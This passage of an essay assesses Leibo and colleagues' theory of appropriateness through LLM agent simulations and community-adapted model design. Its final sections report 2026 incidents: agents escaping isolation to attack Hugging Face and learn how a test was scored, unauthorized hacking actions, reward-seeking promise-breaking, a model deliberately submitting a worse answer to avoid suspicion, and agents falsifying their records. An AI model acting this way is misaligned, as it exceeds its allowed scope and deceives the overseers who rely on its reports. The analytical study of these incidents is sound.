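Dates clearly increased demand for status goods. Another control, in which agents had everyday events but no dates, gave results similar to trading alone. In the run that Cross and colleagues show in detail, asking prices rose sharply for a Chanel handbag and for the Labubu doll, a collectible toy. A Beanie Baby, which they had included as a cheap substitute for the doll, went from $9 to $200. But a MacBook also became much more expensive in that run, although no agent ever saw one on a date. The most expensive item differed between runs, which fits the claim that the choice of status symbol is partly arbitrary.

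For most goods, agents bought less as the price rose. A 1% increase in the price of food went with a fall of about 3% in purchases, but for the Labubu doll it went with a rise of 1.45%. Cross and colleagues call the doll a Veblen good, which strictly means a good that people want more because it costs more. The experiment with fixed prices suggests that higher prices were not increasing demand. When prices could not rise, status goods took up a larger share of purchases, so higher prices had apparently been putting buyers off. Cross and colleagues conclude that social excitement raised demand, which then raised prices.

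They also treat the fixed-price result as evidence against costly signaling, arguing that demand should have collapsed once prices stopped rising. But they fixed prices at their starting levels, where luxury goods already cost more than ordinary ones, so a Rolex would still have signaled wealth. The result shows that demand can grow without rising prices, but not that it would survive if luxuries were cheap.

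Dates also increased demand for invented brands' products, such as the "Serrurier Juliette Handbag", so the effect cannot be explained entirely by what the agents' training text contains about real brands such as Chanel and Rolex. However, Cross and colleagues gave the invented goods similar prices and advertisements to the real ones. An agent could recognize a luxury handbag from these clues and treat it as people in the training text do.

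A more basic problem is that the dates gave agents both examples to copy and a reason to dress well. Someone who meets a new person every evening may want better clothes regardless of what the last partner wore. Cross and colleagues could separate these causes by sending agents on dates without describing anyone's outfit. If demand rose just as much, precedent would not explain the increase.

An extension of the experiment gives better evidence that approval and disapproval can direct demand. Starting on the sixth day, agents went on dates with "influencers" who dismissed mainstream luxury as inauthentic. Some influencers praised hipster goods, and in one run a vintage film camera then sold for between $3,150 and $6,100. Where the influencers praised streetwear instead, a designer sneaker reached $3,400 while demand for hipster goods stayed flat. Both groups of agents went on dates, so the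 desire to dress well cannot explain why they wanted different things.

Cross and colleagues found smaller effects outside the market. When agents had a social life, they shared a politically charged video 42% of the time, up from 29%, and chose to make a large public donation 35% of the time, up from 26%. Cross and colleagues describe sharing the video as the dominant convention, although agents still did nothing 57% of the time.

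Cross and colleagues also compared the Los Angeles agents with agents whose life stories were set in Kerala, India. More than 70% of the Kerala agents chose green for a social media banner even without social contact, while the Los Angeles agents made more varied choices. The researchers present this as evidence that conventions depend on a group's history. But the two populations began with different preferences, so different results were to be expected. The evidence would be stronger if identical populations had developed different conventions.

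### Cooperation and conventions among artificial agents

A 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how well Concordia agents cooperate with strangers. Leibo was one of the organizers, and 25 teams submitted agents. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Teams wrote the code that gathered information and built prompts, but every agent used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages, and played cooperation games on a reality show. In the final evaluation, they faced variations of these scenarios and partners that their designers had not seen.

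On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.426, and only five agents clearly beat a baseline called the rational agent. Scores were between 10 and 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, coordination or following conventions. However, the organizers labelled only the reality show "convention following" in their overview, so other features of that game may have caused the lower scores. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios.

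The contest did not test the theory directly, since teams could use any decision procedure. But it bears on the assumption that a network trained on human text can already behave appropriately among people. Gemma 2 evidently could not do this well enough, at least with the code these teams wrote. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

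Ashery and colleagues studied how agents form a convention when they start without one. In their naming game, two agents at a time try to pick the same name, using their memory of earlier rounds. Whole populations came to agree on a name, and they favored some names over others even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. A small committed minority could also overturn an established choice. The agents' reliance on remembered precedents fits the theory of appropriateness, but the results fit game theory equally well because the agents were trying to coordinate.

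Critics argued that such behavior is indistinguishable from data leakage, meaning that the models may have learned the results of earlier experiments from their training text. They also objected that the game's rules remove names from an agent's list, which makes its next choice trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that the rule is a standard part of the game and that the critics overlook the collective bias and the tipping points. The tipping points are weak evidence against leakage, because they match published findings that the models could have read. The collective bias is stronger evidence, because it did not appear when Ashery and colleagues tested the agents individually.

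Reward-trained agents can also show something like arbitrary norms. Köster and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, placed such agents in a world with a berry whose poison took effect only after a delay. The agents learned to avoid this berry better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when a second rule forbade a harmless berry, because the pointless rule gave them more practice at enforcing rules.

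Leibo and Hadfield were among the co-authors of this study, and Leibo and colleagues cite it when discussing norms that have no material consequences. But the agents had no language model or inherited culture and learned entirely from numerical rewards, so Leibo and colleagues list the study with the reward-based theories they oppose. It shows that a pointless rule can be useful to agents that learn only from reward, so the existence of such rules among humans is not evidence for pattern completion over reward-based theories.

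### Language models as stand-ins for people

In 2023 Vezhnevets and colleagues proposed a ranking of evidence for judging simulations like these. They ranked successful predictions of real people's behavior highest, provided the test data could not have influenced the model, and agreement with existing theories much lower. By this standard, the study of status symbols provides fairly weak evidence, because it involved no human participants and mostly reproduced known effects. Cross and colleagues say they have yet to forecast new behavior. They stress that the Labubu craze took off after their language model's main training cutoff, but they put the doll in the market knowing it had become popular, so the simulation did not pick it out in advance. They also rely on a 2025 paper by Cross, Haber and Yamins, which they say validated such agents against controlled experiments on humans.

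Park and colleagues (2024) compared simulated people with real ones more directly in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They gave language-model agents transcripts of two-hour interviews with more than a thousand Americans. The agents predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey about 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The study measured individual opinions, not how norms spread through a group. The agents in the simulated market had invented life stories, so they couldn't be compared with particular people in this way.

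Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that a model may be accurate for one question or population and inaccurate for another, so researchers need to check each new use. A model may also reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of its members' actual behavior. The Kerala agents' preference for cow's milk in coffee agreed with a survey of Indian coffee drinkers, but Cross and colleagues report no such check of the agents' preference for green banners. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answers. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that language models give less varied responses than people and differ from one another, but they ran all their experiments on a single model.

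### Whether any result could count against the theory

If a simulation is inaccurate, the theory's defenders could blame the language model or the memories researchers gave the agents, so the result would not necessarily count against the theory. Accurate simulations do not rule out reward theories either, because the model can also reproduce what those theories predict.

The influencer experiment shows how flexible the explanations can be. The Chanel handbag kept a high price even after influencers had disparaged it, and Cross and colleagues suggest that older memories of its prestige outweighed the new criticism. If the price had fallen, they could have said the opposite. Their interpretation of what the agents said on their dates is similarly flexible. Many agents criticized consumerism, which might seem to conflict with a desire for status goods, but Cross and colleagues interpret the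 criticism as a subtler way to claim status.

Some of the theory's supporters do not see this as a defect. Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it is "not really correct to speak of evidence for or against a theory", and that a theory should be judged by how much new research it inspires. Leibo and colleagues also judge theories by their usefulness, but their argument from simplicity depends on showing that the theory explains the data. Cross and colleagues promise falsifiable predictions.

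Individual simulations can fail to support a hypothesis. If dates had not increased demand for status goods, that result would have counted against the hypothesis about precedent, at least for that network and those prompts. Reward theories are just as flexible as the theory of appropriateness, so a fair comparison would require both sides to commit to their assumptions before seeing how people behave.

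*Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024) compares reward-trained agents with Concordia agents in similar worlds where they could build houses, trade them or trade building skills under different systems of government. The reward-trained agents did the most building relative to trading under a system that resembled democracy. Among the Concordia agents, the system that produced the most building depended on whether the game master gave more weight to equality or productivity. Dizaji calls the work exploratory, and it has no observations of people in the same situation, so it can't show which kind of agent came closer to human behavior.

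## What the theory proposes for AI, and how deployed systems behave

Leibo and colleagues think much of what people dislike about chatbots comes from chatbots having less information about the situation than their users do. A user usually knows what the product is for, who made it and who else is in the room, while the chatbot has only the text it receives. A system that can't tell whether it is addressing one person in a quiet library or a rowdy group in a casino has to use language that would be acceptable in either place, so it ends up sounding like a corporate helpline. Leibo and colleagues also treat needless refusals as inappropriate behavior, as much of a problem as giving offense.

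Automated content moderation also fails to account for differences between communities. Dias Oliva and colleagues found that software often rates drag queens' posts as highly toxic because the posts contain words that are insults elsewhere but affectionate among drag queens. Both software and human moderators flag posts in African American English as offensive more often than other posts.

In the theory's model, an actor's behavior depends on what is in its workspace, so the obvious remedy for bland chatbots is to add more context to it. Developers could include the user's region, the type of app, the day's news and local holidays in the prompt without retraining the model. But chatbots are also bland for commercial reasons. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, they represent the companies that run them, and a company would want to avoid embarrassing headlines even if it knew everything about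 its users.

Giving a system more context also reduces users' privacy. People have good reason to keep some of the most useful details private, such as their age, race or whereabouts, and a model that has these details can easily learn to discriminate. Leibo and colleagues suggest processing such data on the user's own device. They also suggest that a system might not need the data if people sorted themselves into communities with their own bots, since anyone who opens a comedy-writing app has already shown what kind of conversation they want. This would help less with a bot for people who share an illness, because using it would itself reveal something sensitive.

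### Four principles and a family of models

*Societal and technological progress* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes four design principles. Contextual grounding means giving a system rich information about its surroundings. Community customization lets the people who use a system shape the norms it follows. Continual adaptation means the system keeps learning from feedback, because norms change. Polycentric governance, a term from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, spreads decisions about appropriate behavior among many overlapping authorities.

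Under the proposal, a company would train a general base model and be responsible for its basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Developers and communities would adapt their own copies, and others could copy the adapted versions. A comedy app for a religiously conservative country and one for a liberal country could start from the same base model but allow different jokes. Individual users could make smaller adjustments. Governments would set standards for the technology and for the organizations that govern it, for example by requiring every model's written principles to forbid defamation.

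Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit norms and match each kind to methods for adapting a model. Developers can supply explicit norms through a system prompt, which is text placed ahead of every conversation, or through retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, instills implicit norms by changing the network's weights. Leibo and colleagues expect prompts to work best for broad prohibitions, such as a ban on obscenity, and training to work better for fine distinctions, though training is slower and more expensive. Constitutional AI combines the two approaches, because developers write principles in ordinary language and then train the model to follow them.

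The match is only approximate. For example, a prompt containing 50 past decisions by a forum's moderators can convey a standard that none of the moderators could put into words. That standard is an implicit norm by the theory's definition, but it reaches the model through the prompt.

### A forum that trains its own moderator

Leibo and colleagues name moderation bots as the most obvious tool for an online community to adapt. Suppose a forum for amateur comedians wants one. Its volunteers copy a general model, or one that a similar forum has already adapted. They write a system prompt that bans threats but allows crude jokes, and connect the bot to an archive of past bans so it can look up similar cases. Then they fine-tune it on exchanges that longtime members consider typical. Leibo and colleagues cite Zhou et al. (2023) to suggest that a small, carefully chosen set of examples may be enough.

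After that, the bot would learn from members' approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues call sanctioning a "universal API", meaning a common interface through which people can correct machines the way they correct one another. They think a button for praise or blame would miss too much, so the bot should also detect disapproval in ordinary replies and notice when someone abruptly ends a conversation. It could also learn from watching members rebuke each other. If regulars always object when someone mocks a first-time performer, the bot could start flagging such posts even though no written rule mentions them.

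People can abuse this openness. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive language. Leibo and colleagues recommend that a bot assess whose feedback to trust, and that its operators test newly learned norms before the bot uses them. Both precautions are sensible, but a bot needs some idea of the forum's norms before it can tell which members represent them. Testing also delays the bot's adaptation, which could matter when a harmless word suddenly becomes a slur.

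A well-trained bot benefits every member, including those who never correct it, so each has a reason to free-ride and leave the correcting to others. Leibo and colleagues reply that people who correct others show that they belong to the group, and so earn its trust. This gives members a reason to rebuke one another in public, but little reason to correct the bot in private. The members who do correct it may also be stricter than the rest, in which case the bot would learn stricter standards than most members hold. People who disliked the result could move to another forum, although Leibo and colleagues admit that this is hard for anyone whose friends stay behind.

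An extremist forum could use the same tools to write a system prompt telling its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. Leibo and colleagues see no single answer to the hard question of whether the base model's provider should prevent this. They suggest involving many groups in drafting a policy on which adaptations to allow. They are firmer about companion bots, which people use as friends or partners. Someone who sends hateful jokes to a companion and gets similar jokes back may conclude that such jokes are normal. Leibo and colleagues therefore want companions to represent the norms of the wider society as well as their user's tastes, and to object mildly when the user breaks those norms.

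But somebody has to decide what the wider society's norms are. Leibo and colleagues recognize this danger when they describe a government requiring all chatbots to reprimand impolite users as "relatively dystopian". Their design leaves similar decisions about basic safeguards to the company that provides the base model. That company has a lot of power over communities that depend on its servers, but much less over those that can download the model and train the safeguards away. Under polycentric governance, many authorities could share these decisions, but that doesn't settle which should prevail when they disagree about an extremist forum.

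### AI systems as bearers of obligations

If the comedians' bot causes harm, a court can find the people who run it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider AI agents that have no identifiable owner. An agent might earn enough to pay for its servers and keep running for years after its owner dies. They compare such an agent to a merchant ship whose owner lives abroad or hides behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or cancel a registration it needs to do business.

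Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can separate and recombine to solve particular problems. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. By the same reasoning, a society could make an AI agent liable for damages without giving it a vote or first deciding whether it has feelings. Some communities might instead want to protect an AI system, for example if it was trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and her family has come to treat it as an ancestor.

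An AI agent can copy itself and return under a new name, which makes it hard to penalize. Leibo and colleagues suggest permanent digital identities, or a rule that every agent must have supervisors who share its penalties. Both would rely on base model providers to refuse service to agents without valid credentials. This would give a few large companies much control over who can take part in the economy, which fits poorly with the aim of spreading authority widely.

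Leibo and colleagues also hope penalties would deter agents, citing an argument that an agent with property has something to lose. But under their theory, a penalty can influence an agent only if it changes the agent's memory or weights. Confiscating an agent's money might compensate a victim without changing what the agent does next.

### Whether AI failures look like forgetting a role

In 2024 Leibo and colleagues wrote that when language models fail, they seem to forget which part they are supposed to play. Their example was the jailbreak, in which a user talks a chatbot out of its safeguards. They contrasted this with an older fear that systems trained by reward might pursue a goal while ignoring the damage they caused. Several incidents in 2026 look more like the older fear.

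In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills in which some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and that many of them looked for ways to cheat. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find out how the test was scored. Agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task, and they seem to have put passing the test ahead of staying within that task.

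Inaccurate context may explain some other cases. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which testers had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Breaking into a computer is appropriate in a simulated exercise but wrong on a stranger's server, and Claude had false information about which it was doing.

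In another case, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The other 112 runs had no such actions, so the task alone does not explain the behavior.

Training may explain this kind of behavior. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task over honesty, but only 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an earlier version, the figures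 were 40% and 24%. Further training had apparently made the model's behavior depend much more on its beliefs about what the grader rewarded. These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not show how often publicly released models would do the same.

Leibo and colleagues could describe the late version as extremely sensitive to sanctions, but only to the grader's. A bot on the comedians' forum could have a similar problem if it were trained with one of the methods they suggest, which uses people's emotional reactions as a reward signal for further training. It might learn to please whoever reacts most strongly instead of learning what the forum considers acceptable. Leibo and colleagues discuss chatbots' tendency to agree with users mainly as a possible cause of political polarization, but it is just as much a problem for a system that learns from approval.

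The OpenAI incident is also relevant to a 2024 prediction that machines talking to one another could develop their own norms and drift away from human values. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agents formed a hierarchy with its own management rules. According to Wijk and colleagues, they used shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. The agents clearly shared these practices, which appeared within days. Under the theory, the practices would count as norms only if the agents also shared a habit of disapproving of any agent that ignored them, and a signal to stop work can be useful without that disapproval.

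### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Normative competence takes more than recognizing norms, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that a model can recognize a limit and still ignore it. Recognizing a norm can even help a model hide a violation. Højmark and colleagues mention a case documented by Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's view that such behavior probably came from trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal.

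The theory allows that people can know a norm and still not follow it. People in a hurry cut short the customary chat about the weather, and people who can't afford the expected gift may give a cheaper one. Leibo and colleagues could also point out that a model starts from a different workspace when it answers a question than when it carries out a task. When someone asks whether an attack would be harmful, the likely continuation is what a sensible adviser would say. Halfway through a hacking challenge, the workspace is full of failed attempts and possible targets, and the likely continuation is another attempt. On this view, the model is now playing the part of a determined hacker, and the norm it could state in another conversation has little influence on what it does.

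This could explain why a model might condemn hacking in conversation but still do it during a task. It is a less convincing explanation for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they noted that the attack was out of scope and went ahead anyway. The norm was in the workspace, but something else in the workspace or the weights outweighed it. The theory allows for this but doesn't provide a way to predict which influence will be stronger. The findings on reward-seeking at least suggest a specific influence, the model's belief about what will earn a high score.

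Leibo and colleagues give a better reply in their 2025 essay, where they ask what would happen if AI systems became powerful enough to manipulate or ignore people's feedback. They expect some AI systems to seek power, as some people do, and would rather build institutions that stop anyone from dominating than perfect every system's motives. Human societies do not depend on everyone obeying the norms they know, and a society with AI systems might not have to either. They say this requires feedback that comes from many independent sources and becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it.

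They do not explain how feedback could become stronger in this way, and people can sanction only the behavior they see. The agents in the OpenAI incident tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification in about 7% of the records they evaluated, all of it on a small scale. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The volunteers who run a comedy forum would be far less likely to catch a bot that hid its actions.
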